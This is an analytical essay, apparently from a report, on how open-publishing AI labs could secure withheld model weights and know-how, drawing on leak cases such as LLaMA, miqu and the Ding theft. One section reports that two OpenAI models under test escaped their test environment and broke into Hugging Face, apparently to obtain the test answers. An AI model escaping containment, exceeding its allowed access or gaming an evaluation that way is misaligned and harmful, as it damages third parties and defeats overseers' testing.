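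The problem persisted two years later. Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the companies on Forbes's list of fifty leading private AI firms, except a few with no GitHub presence, and found that 65% had leaked working passwords, tokens or keys. One company's leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models. However, the sample included many firms that keep their main products closed. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public code repositories, and Wiz found no leaks from another that had sixty. Some leaks came from employees' personal accounts, which exist whether or not the employer publishes anything.

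Those two companies are extremes, and Wiz did not report whether firms that publish more also leak more. Other things being equal, more uploads must create more opportunities for a mistake. Judging by the company with sixty repositories, good management of passwords and tokens can offset the added risk, as Wiz also concluded.

A lab can remove most of the risk by keeping withheld models out of reach of its publishing tools. After the Microsoft exposure, Wiz recommended separate storage accounts for anything a company shares externally, so that a faulty link exposes only files meant for the public. Similarly, a token that can upload papers and released models should have no access to withheld ones. A hundred people could then make mistakes while publishing without exposing a withheld model. This is much less disruptive than asking a hundred researchers to stop publishing.

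### Did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion reach private models?

A lab that keeps a withheld model in a private repository on a publishing platform also depends on the platform's own security. Hugging Face has had at least two serious breaches. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for sharing AI applications. In the second breach, in July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

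Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that intruders had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and said that the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. According to a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same number. By Hugging Face's account, then, the intruders did not reach any customer's private models.

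Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the five datasets were only the customer content, and that the intruders also got into an internal database, credentials and some of the company's source code. OpenAI's technical report confirms that its models downloaded four private code repositories and took data from private archives. Dubach also warns that finding no sign of a mass download in the logs examined does not prove that nothing else was taken.

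The private models may have escaped theft mainly because the intruders were looking for something else. It is unclear whether their access would have let them download private models. Either way, a withheld model doesn't belong on a platform built mainly to distribute files to the public. A lab can keep it on separate machines and still publish everything else through Hugging Face.

### Restricting a model that people already have

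One of the two models in the intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI's response gives a rare view of a developer locking down a model in a hurry. OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, OpenAI connected its models with the intrusion on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported that every job using that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On July 29 they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI also moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them.

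The first lockdown missed a version of the prototype, even though only a small number of employees had used it and the company does not release the weights of its leading models. A publish-by-default lab could have a much harder search, because it might have to check shared research servers, personal laptops and any repository where someone saved an intermediate version. It also can't be sure it has found every copy, because an employee who made a private one before the decision to withhold the model may not disclose it.

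The lab therefore needs to restrict copying before it knows whether it will withhold the model. It could keep every new model that might prove dangerous behind a use-only interface until safety tests finish, then release the ones that pass. This would inconvenience researchers somewhat for a few weeks or months, even with models that turn out to be harmless. If the lab waits for the test results before restricting access, hundreds of people may already have had the chance to copy the file.

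## What happens when outside researchers and partners hold copies?

A lab can restrict its own staff and servers, but once a university group or a customer has the weights, the security of those weights depends on that organisation's passwords, people and willingness to keep its word.

Outside researchers and partners can get copies of a model in several ways. In open research, the usual way is gated access, in which the developer gives the weights to approved applicants who accept its terms. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it shared GPT-2 with a few university partners before the full release in 2019. A company may also send an early version to selected customers to run on their own machines, and organisations that build a model together may each hold a copy from the start.

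Some people also belong to a lab and a university at once, including leaders of Meta's FAIR. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research until May 2025, was also a professor at McGill University (Fortune, 2025), and Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University throughout his time at Meta. FAIR's Paris office took on doctoral students whose theses a French university supervised. People with dual affiliations can use a model on Meta's machines without their university receiving a copy, but everyday work may lead them to make one. A doctoral student may have a second laptop, an account on a university's computers and a supervisor outside the company, and copying a model across for an experiment seems harmless if the lab plans to release it anyway. There seems to be no documented leak of weights through someone with a dual affiliation. Requiring withheld weights to stay on company machines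 would remove most of the risk.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta limited them to noncommercial research to "prevent misuse" and promised to decide on access case by case. It gave out the files because it thought researchers without full access to large models had struggled to understand how they work and to reduce their biases and falsehoods. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research labs could apply through an online form, and Meta sent those it approved a download link.

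The restriction lasted about a week. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent, a way of sharing large files directly between users' computers, on the message board 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday, 2 March, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday, 3 March. Someone then proposed on LLaMA's GitHub page that Meta add the torrent link to "save bandwidth".

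Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than sixteen hours. While waiting, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found the working link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used it to download LLaMA from Meta's own servers and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. Presser then told everyone about the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. That night Presser spent ninety minutes copying the models to a commercial storage service, and changed a public download script to fetch them from there.

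The size of the files gave no protection here, because Meta had set up its servers to send LLaMA to people outside the company.

The link is also the best evidence about who leaked the models. Because Meta generated such links for applicants, Presser thought the leaker was probably an approved applicant and not a Meta employee. Presser expected that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier designed for tracing leaks, which may well have been the same link. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. A match would show only whose link it was, because an approved researcher could have forwarded it to a friend or lost control of an email account. The motive is unknown, although "llamanon" posted in a discussion for chatbot hobbyists, which suggests that the leaker wanted to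 share the model rather than sell it.

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company's release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta said it had handled LLaMA in the same way as its earlier models and did not plan to change, Nellis reports in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Meta did ask websites to take copies down, and after it sent a notice on 20 March, GitHub acted against a network of 403 linked repositories (Meta, 2023).

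By then it was too late to contain the model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user running the largest version on a single professional AI chip and another running the 13-billion version on a laptop, and notes that the restrictions now mainly bound honest people. A Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca held back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly complained to CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public, but that any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

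In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable, given the "seemingly minimal" protections. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosted access or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also acknowledged that having the full model allows some research and testing that is harder with closed systems.

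It is unclear how many people Meta approved. In July, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, but that figure counts requests rather than approvals, and some probably came after the leak. The Decoder cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without much questioning, which is weak evidence but consistent with how quickly the model leaked.

In the July announcement, Meta also released its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download and use commercially. According to Fortune (2024), the leaked LLaMA had become popular with developers, who liked having a powerful model for free. The leak may therefore have strengthened the case for openness inside Meta, but it didn't settle the matter. LeCun later described weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to open Llama 2, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

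### Other models that partners held

Meta had used the same procedure nine months before LLaMA. It openly released its OPT language models with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the larger OPT-175B on request (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Almost the same groups were eligible as for LLaMA. No leak of OPT-175B made news as LLaMA's did. If Meta really did treat the two models alike, stricter vetting is unlikely to explain the difference.

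A likelier reason is that few people could have used a leaked copy. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B is about 350 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least five of the 80-gigabyte chips on which Meta trained it. LLaMA's smaller versions ran on home computers, and they appeared a few months after ChatGPT made millions of people curious about language models. A dangerous frontier model would be even harder to run than OPT-175B, but a state or a criminal group with the hardware would want it much more. OPT-175B's apparent security therefore gives little reason to trust the same procedure with such a model.

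Mistral's leak in early 2024 involved customers rather than researchers. A model named "miqu" appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face, and The Decoder reported that early testers found it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tests. Users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately, but chief executive Arthur Mensch blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. The employee had posted an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 so it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the customers had kept the model private for about six months at most.

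Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, compressing it by storing each number less precisely, and had added a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. Neither the watermark nor the identifier in LLaMA's download link prevented a leak. The leakers may not have known about them, or may not have expected serious consequences. Mensch's reaction suggests that it would have been reasonable not to expect any. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo recalled Mensch joking that whoever posted the model "might consider attribution". Mistral kept selling access to closed models alongside its open ones, according to Fortune (2025).

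Stability AI, a British company that releases image generators, had two early leaks. In August 2022 it offered approved researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, hosted on Hugging Face. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said a public release would follow soon. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records a reported leak on 4chan before that release and dates the incident to 17 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) dates the public release to 22 August, so the reported leak made the weights available only a few days early.

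In June 2023 Stability AI used a similar arrangement for a successor, SDXL 0.9. Researchers applied with an academic email address, and the company planned a full release for mid-July. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* bound anyone who clicked "I Accept" or used the software. The files still leaked. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told a user that Stability wanted the leaked model removed, and the user deleted it. The leak presumably came before the full release, since removing the files afterwards would have achieved little.

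In October 2022 Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. This was not a leak in the ordinary sense, because Runway had helped to create the model. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had led the work on Stable Diffusion, while Stability supplied the computing. According to julien-c, a Hugging Face employee writing in the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Stability asked for version 1.5 to be removed and called it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability then withdrew its request.

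The two companies evidently disagreed about who controlled the model. Runway's chief executive described version 1.5 as a continuation of research that Runway had helped to create and publish. In testimony to the US Senate the following year, Brooks (2023), representing Stability, said that the company had taken over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. The licence for the earlier versions also let people distribute modified versions, which probably made it harder for Stability to claim that a further-trained version was secret.

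Several users in the discussion believed that Stability had delayed version 1.5 to make it harder to produce pornographic images of real people. If they were right, this case is the closest to a developer withholding a model for safety reasons. Stability failed to withhold it because a partner had a copy and a plausible right to publish it, so no one needed to steal or secretly leak it.

| Model | Who else held copies | How many | How long it stayed in | What the developer did next |
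|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | Approved researchers | Unknown | No well-known leak | Used the same procedure for LLaMA |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Approved researchers | Unknown | Until a few days before release | Released it as planned |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Runway, a co-developer | At least one organisation | Until Runway published it | Asked for removal, then withdrew the request |
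| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers | Unknown; over 100,000 requests by July | About a week | Sought takedowns, then released Llama 2 openly |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Approved researchers | Unknown | Probably a few weeks at most | Sought takedowns, then released version 1.0 |
| miqu (2024) | Early-access customers | "A few" | Six months at most | Confirmed the leak and joked about credit |

### Would a lab guard a dangerous model better?

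Nevo thinks LLaMA and miqu reveal little about the security of a model that a lab is determined to keep. He told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta gave LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to open it anyway, and that Mistral was also lax with its customers. RAND's study of securing weights was about a different situation, in which a capable attacker steals a model that a company badly wants to keep.

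The claim that Meta planned to open LLaMA anyway seems too strong. Months later, Meta's leaders were still debating whether to release Llama 2, and the first LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. But Nevo's main point is hard to dispute, because if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, no company would email download links to everyone who filled in a form with a university address. The Stability cases also support Nevo, since a company that intends to publish a model in three weeks has little reason to spend two weeks vetting applicants.

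Critics of open labs can reply that treating copies casually is the habit that worries them. People who have shared many models one way tend to share the next one the same way, even when it needs different treatment. Meta reused its OPT-175B procedure for LLaMA, although far more people could run LLaMA and therefore misuse it. Stability returned to gated downloads ten months after its first leak. The Microsoft team that released WizardLM-2 without a safety test was also following an old routine.

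The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Reusing a procedure that sometimes leaks is careless only if the leaks matter, and neither Meta nor Stability seems to have thought they mattered much. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a lab is unable to guard its copies or doesn't bother to. A better test would be a lab that considered a model dangerous, still gave copies to partners, and tried hard to keep them secure. None of the six cases qualifies, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 may come close.

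Having more recipients raises the risk of a leak, however seriously the lab takes security. Suppose Meta had approved only 1% of those 100,000 requests, and had chosen so carefully that each of the thousand recipients had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak would still have been 63%. With ten recipients it would have been 1%. The true probabilities are unknown, and calling a model dangerous could raise or lower them, because most researchers would take more care with it but a buyer would also offer more for it.

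An outside recipient is also usually harder to monitor than an employee. Meta could not see who else used a university's server, whether an applicant had left the university, or whether a student had made a second copy. Approving one applicant may therefore give access to a whole research group and anyone who can break into its machines. A lab can write better contracts and vet people more thoroughly, but it can't monitor hundreds of other organisations the way it monitors its own staff.

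So Nevo is probably right that the leaks are weak evidence of how well Meta or Mistral could guard a file on their own servers. They are much stronger evidence against giving a large group gated access, which would be unsafe for a dangerous model even if the lab's attitude to secrecy were perfect. This is fairly good news for open labs, because a rule that withheld weights never go to outside organisations is easier to introduce than a change in how hundreds of researchers think about secrecy, and a few people who control the file can enforce it.

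### What hosted access changes

Hosted access lets outside researchers work with a model without holding a copy, so the weights could leak only if the developer's own security failed. A researcher who loses a hosted account keeps only the model's answers, whereas everyone who had downloaded LLaMA still had the files after Meta closed the download link.

Outsiders can do many kinds of testing through hosted access, without a copy of the model's weights. Stability AI said that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day before Stable Diffusion's release, and testing an image generator that way doesn't require its weights. Hosted access would also let biologists check whether a language model gives useful help with a pathogen, or let security researchers see whether they can talk it out of its refusals.

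Other research needs the weights, or at least much deeper access than an ordinary hosted service offers. Interpretability researchers have to see the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Researchers studying whether safeguards survive fine-tuning have to retrain the model, and those who want to compress it or change its design have to work on the weights directly.

Even ordinary comparisons become less reliable when researchers can't be sure what is running on the server. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they compared OPT-175B with OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could use only through a paid service. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on one reading test. OPT-175B did considerably better on a test of detecting hate speech, but they suspected that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the service that weren't part of the original GPT-3. With a copy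 of the weights, they could have tested the original model directly.

A developer can narrow this gap without giving out copies. Nevo suggests that staff run approved programs on the server that holds the weights, and outsiders could work the same way. They could submit code to measure the model's internal activity or fine-tune it, and receive only the results. This is close to the restricted environment the senators asked Meta about. Running such a system takes engineers and computing power, and the developer still decides which experiments to allow. A researcher who suspects that a company's safety claims are false has good reason not to want that company approving each test. Independent reviewers could make some of those decisions, but a researcher with a private copy would still have more freedom.

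These drawbacks are a strong reason not to replace all gated releases with hosted ones. They matter much less for a single withheld model, because the lab would not let most outside researchers download it anyway, and without hosted access they may realistically get no access at all. A lab could give outsiders hosted access to the dangerous model and let them download its weaker predecessors, which would often be good enough for developing a method. The controlled testing of GLM-5.3 by security partners in 2026 showed that publish-by-default developers can work this way.

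Hosted access has weaknesses too. People can share or steal accounts, and some used Anthropic's Mythos without authorisation through a contractor. Users can also try to distil the model. Both problems are serious if the model is dangerous, but the developer can respond by closing accounts and limiting how many questions users can ask.

It also does little about co-developers, who may hold the weights because they helped to train them. Before training begins, the partners would have to agree on where copies will be kept, who can decide to withhold the model, and whether one partner can publish over another's objection. Waiting until after the safety tests may be too late, because the partners may disagree about the results and each may already have the weights.

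## What can departing researchers and published papers give away?

Rules about who may hold a copy protect files, but not what researchers remember after resigning or what the lab has already published. Researchers can remember ideas, rough numbers and which experiments failed. Weights, large programs and chip designs are far too big to memorise, so a departing researcher who wants them has to copy the files before leaving, and the lab can watch for that. Published methods can spread without anyone leaving, because anyone can read them.

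### What fits in a researcher's head

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts for their study of know-how. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker. The researchers also interviewed eight people at greater length.

The result is a list of 44 routes by which know-how can get out. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier study of weights, since a hacker inside a company's network can look for either. The six new ones are:

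- former employees;
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes on secrets.

All but the last work mainly because know-how can be small enough to say aloud or read off a screen. A terabyte of weights is too large to leave that way, but the people who need a training method to do their jobs still know it when they go home every evening.

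The experts ranked these human routes as the highest priority, above hacking. Their ranking is informed opinion, and nobody has counted actual leaks. Most of the twenty experts were security specialists, including three who specialized in attacks that work through people, and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research. They may know more about how spies recruit scientists than about how much a rival laboratory learns from a new hire.

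Some know-how is too extensive to remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a custom training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. A departing researcher can describe how such a system works, but the new employer still has to write it. But people also remember some things that papers usually leave out. In their notes on the workshop, the researchers count "knowing what does not work" as part of an insight. Someone who watched three expensive training runs fail can save the next employer from paying to repeat them.

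A training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though anyone else could sell it on. It also goes out of date. One estimate is that better algorithms halve the computing needed about every eight months. If so, a secret that halves the cost of training is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. A researcher who left two years ago probably knows little that still gives a rival an edge, but one who left the team behind a withheld model last month may know a lot.

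A lab that publishes by default has fewer secrets for departing researchers to give away. But its papers on earlier models also explain most of how to build the next one, so a rival only needs to learn what changed. If the withheld model differs from a published predecessor by one new training technique, a departing researcher only has to explain that technique. If it differs mainly in size, the researcher may have no secret to give away.

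Researchers at an open lab also have to use more judgement, because they may discuss nearly everything and have to remember the exceptions. At a company that publishes nothing, they can follow the simpler rule of not discussing their work, even at a conference dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that people often can't tell a protected detail from a publishable one, and that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

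### Where the authors of Llama went

Fourteen people wrote the paper that introduced LLaMA in February 2023. By May 2025 only three of them still worked at Meta, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, which traced the others through their LinkedIn profiles. Five had gone to Mistral, two of them as co-founders. The other six were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere, Thinking Machines Lab and Kyutai, a French research laboratory.

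The eleven departing researchers had spent an average of about five and a half years at Meta. Seven of them left within roughly the first half of 2023, just as the model was becoming well known. Such departures were not unusual at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* cites an earlier Wall Street Journal count, which found that eight of OPT's nineteen authors had also left.

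Mistral shows how quickly departing researchers can build a similar model elsewhere. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, about three months after three of the LLaMA authors left Meta to join it. Mistral reported that the model beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 almost twice its size on every test the company ran.

It is hard to say how much of that depended on knowledge the researchers brought with them. Meta had published LLaMA's design and training method, so a team with no former Meta staff could have started from the same paper. Mistral had also raised over €100 million, and one of its founders, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind. The departing researchers' experience surely saved time, but we can't separate its effect from that of the money and published work. Even these researchers found it useful to start from existing weights, and built the model that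 leaked as miqu on top of Llama 2.

Closed labs lose people too. In June 2025 Meta hired four researchers from OpenAI, including the head of its perception team and Shengjia Zhao, who soon became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs (Fortune, 2025). The same year SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated that 64% of Meta's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI, 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. The figures predate Meta's hiring spree and reorganisation, but they show a much larger gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep their best models closed, than between OpenAI and Meta. Turnover seems to depend far more on the company than on whether it publishes.

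Even the lowest of these departure rates, though, is high when the aim is to protect know-how. Suppose thirty people know the details of a breakthrough, in line with Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of dozens in Situational Awareness. If 64% of staff remain after two years, about a fifth leave each year, or six of the thirty. At Anthropic's rate, about three would leave. A lab should therefore expect some of the thirty to change jobs, even if it can reasonably hope that none will ever steal a file.

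### Does mobility make secrecy pointless?

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by a Google researcher. The memo argued that Google could not keep its technology secret because its researchers regularly left for other companies, and that it should assume its rivals knew whatever it knew as long as people kept moving. It also described how quickly hobbyists had made cheap improvements to LLaMA after that model leaked, and concluded that Google would do better to lead the open community than to compete with it. These were one employee's views, and Google did not adopt them. Its AI lab instead tightened its rules on publishing research.

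The argument assumes that each departing researcher knows everything. That may have been nearly true of a research lab where people talked freely across teams, but it depends on how a company organises its work, which the company can change. A researcher who cleaned data may know little about how another team trained the model to reason.

A year later, Aschenbrenner predicted nearly the opposite. He wrote in Situational Awareness that open models were good because, until recently, everybody had published everything. Now that the leading labs had stopped, he expected them to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, with an advantage worth ten or even a hundred times more computing power.

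So far the gap has stayed smaller than Aschenbrenner expected. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates it at less than a year. That seems closer to the memo's view than to his, but people changing jobs are only one possible reason. Developers of open models have also distilled closed ones and made discoveries of their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones in early 2025 using roughly a tenth of the computing, at least partly thanks to new methods. Rivals can also learn some secrets by using a product once it is on sale. Anyone who used a "reasoning" model could see that it worked through a problem at length before answering.

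The memo goes too far in treating a short-lived secret as worthless. The closed labs have kept a lead of some months even though their staff moved constantly between them, though some of that lead comes from more computing power rather than secrecy. For a lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous, a few months may be enough to warn those who would have to defend against it, such as the makers of vulnerable software. Google's worry was commercial, and a few months matter less to a company that wants a lasting advantage.

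### What a leaver has to copy

The best-documented theft by an AI engineer was entirely a theft of files. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the systems it builds from other companies' chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

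Meanwhile Ding was preparing to leave. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

According to the original 2024 indictment, he avoided detection by pasting material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. The judge later called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it went on for eleven months at a company with some of the best security in the industry.

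In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

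Ding was sentenced to under a year in prison, though each theft count carried up to ten. That is a small penalty compared with what a rival might pay for the same files, and other engineers will have noticed. But he also spent about two and a half years under prosecution before he was sentenced, so the case is a stronger deterrent than the prison term alone.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the danger from former employees with what is evidently Ding's case, though they don't name him. It doesn't fit very well, because Ding was still an employee when he took everything the jury convicted him of taking. He also couldn't have carried it out in his memory, since a chip design is useless without the details. The case is good evidence for controls on copying, but weak evidence about what an honest engineer remembers after leaving.

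In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, copied confidential files about its Grok models from a work laptop to personal storage shortly before resigning, and then tried to conceal the copying. This is only one side's account, so it is weak evidence of what happened, but it does suggest that xAI could reconstruct a good deal from its records afterwards.

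These cases probably overstate how much know-how leaves in stolen files rather than in people's heads. Prosecutors can show a jury the logs from a copied file, but a conversation at a new job leaves no such record. Much of what departing researchers pass on is also legal, because the law lets people use their general skill and experience wherever they work.

Many companies cut off an employee's access on the day they resign, and some check what the person downloaded in the preceding weeks. These measures would have missed Ding, who had uploaded his files more than seven months before he resigned. An open lab therefore has to limit copying of a withheld model from the start, not only once someone gives notice.

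### AlphaFold 3: a published method without the weights

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They published the method in detail, including pseudocode (step-by-step instructions that a programmer can turn into software), but didn't release the working code or the weights. Scientists could use the model through a free website that limited the number of predictions per day and the choice of molecules. These restrictions were at least partly commercial, because Isomorphic uses the model to look for drugs.

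More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. Others did not wait:

| Date in 2024 | Developer | What it released | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Baidu | HelixFold3 | Reported similar accuracy on most types of molecule |
| 9 September | Chai Discovery | Chai-1 | 77% on a standard test of placing drug-like molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
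| 11 November | Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 3's own code, with weights for approved academics | The original |
| Mid-November | MIT researchers | Boltz-1, with its training code, for any use | Reported similar accuracy |

Outsiders matched the model on an important test in about four months, working mostly from the paper. The developers of the copies reported the accuracy figures themselves and had good reason to choose favorable tests, but several teams independently got similar results.

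Four months is probably near the fast end for rebuilding a withheld model. AlphaFold 3's training data was mostly public, in an archive where biologists have deposited protein structures for decades. The model is also far smaller than a frontier language model, so a start-up could afford to train an equivalent. Many groups had spent years working with its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, after DeepMind released the weights and the code for running it, though not the code for training it. Few organisations could follow a recipe for a frontier language model even if its developer published every step, but those few would include the state-backed and commercial rivals that a lab may worry about most. Outsiders also rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 from published information in 2019, when such models were still cheap to train.

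The paper's pseudocode also contained several apparent mistakes, according to Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that wrote its own version and had to work out what DeepMind had really done. A former member of the AlphaFold team could have cleared these up quickly. A competent group can get most of the method from a paper, then learn the corrections and the failed experiments from one experienced recruit. A publish-by-default lab with normal staff turnover provides both the paper and the potential recruit.

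If a lab withholds a model's weights because the capability is dangerous, publishing the method undoes much of the benefit of withholding them. Anyone able to rebuild the model will have it within months, and if one of them posts it, everyone else will have it too. A lab that withholds weights for commercial reasons may still gain something from publishing the method, since customers will often pay for the original.

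### Why trading firms keep their secrets

Aschenbrenner's best counterexample to the Google memo is quantitative trading firms, which make money by spotting patterns in prices that others have missed. Several people told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms stay profitable for years. If secrets that small can be kept in an industry where people change jobs, a training method might be kept secret too.

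The evidence is second-hand and suffers from survivorship bias, because firms that lost their secrets are no longer around to serve as examples. Surviving firms can lose secrets too. Jane Street, which Situational Awareness gives as its example, sued the hedge fund Millennium and two former Jane Street traders in April 2024. It accused them of taking a strategy for trading Indian options that had earned Jane Street around $1 billion the year before. The defendants denied it, and the parties settled that December.

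Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what protects these firms, but the main arrangements are well known in the industry.

Firms give a large share of their profits to the employees who know the most, so those employees would lose a lot of money by leaving. An open lab could do the same for the few dozen people who know how it made a withheld model. This would be costly because rivals offer leading researchers enormous sums. Large companies such as Meta can afford it, but a non-profit or a university group could not.

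Many firms also make leavers wait, often on full pay, before joining a competitor. The wait is commonly a year and sometimes longer. This would protect ordinary AI know-how quite well. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, so a trick that halved the computing needed would have lost most of its value by the time the researcher could use it elsewhere. However, California, where much of the AI industry is based, refuses to enforce almost all such agreements. Labs elsewhere have more choice, and DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly made some staff wait up to a year. Researchers who chose an open lab for its freedom would probably resent such a clause more than traders do, and might refuse to sign one.

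Trading firms can keep secrets partly because rivals that learn them have reason to keep them too. A profitable trading pattern fades as more firms exploit it, so a secret that reaches one competitor may spread no further. An open lab can't copy this protection, because a departing researcher's new employer may also be an open lab that gains prestige by publishing. If a researcher took a method from Meta to a company like Mistral, it could end up in a paper or a downloadable model, available to everyone.

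The comparison with trading firms shows that the memo is wrong to claim mobility makes secrecy hopeless, but it gives little reason for confidence in open labs. Trading firms delay the spread of their secrets through money, contracts and a culture in which nobody expects to publish. An open lab could achieve some of the same delay for one small team, but it would be expensive.

### Which kind of security mobility threatens

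Departing researchers add little risk to the weights themselves. A researcher who never had permission to copy the file can't take it along, and one who remembers where the lab keeps it still has to break in. High turnover means more people will have had access over time, so the lab has to remove old permissions promptly and let only a few people copy the file. If it does both, the weights could stay secure even if half the researchers left in a year.

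Departing researchers seriously undermine the harder aim of keeping anyone else from gaining the same capability. Whatever the lab does, some of the people who know how it made the model will work for its competitors within a year, and most will break no rule by doing their new jobs well. The lab can slow this down by telling fewer people the whole method and paying them to stay. No one knows how much time that gains, because no one has measured how long a method takes to spread by job changes alone.

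The lab has much more control over its papers than over what departing researchers disclose, but researchers' usual instincts are a poor guide to what it should publish. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, far more insisted on sharing methods than on sharing trained models. A lab that follows those instincts will withhold a dangerous model's weights but publish how it made them. That is a sensible compromise against a small group that could never train the model itself, but a rival with its own data centres could use the published methods to train a similar one.

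## Which open-leaning AI developers have kept models closed, and did they stay closed?

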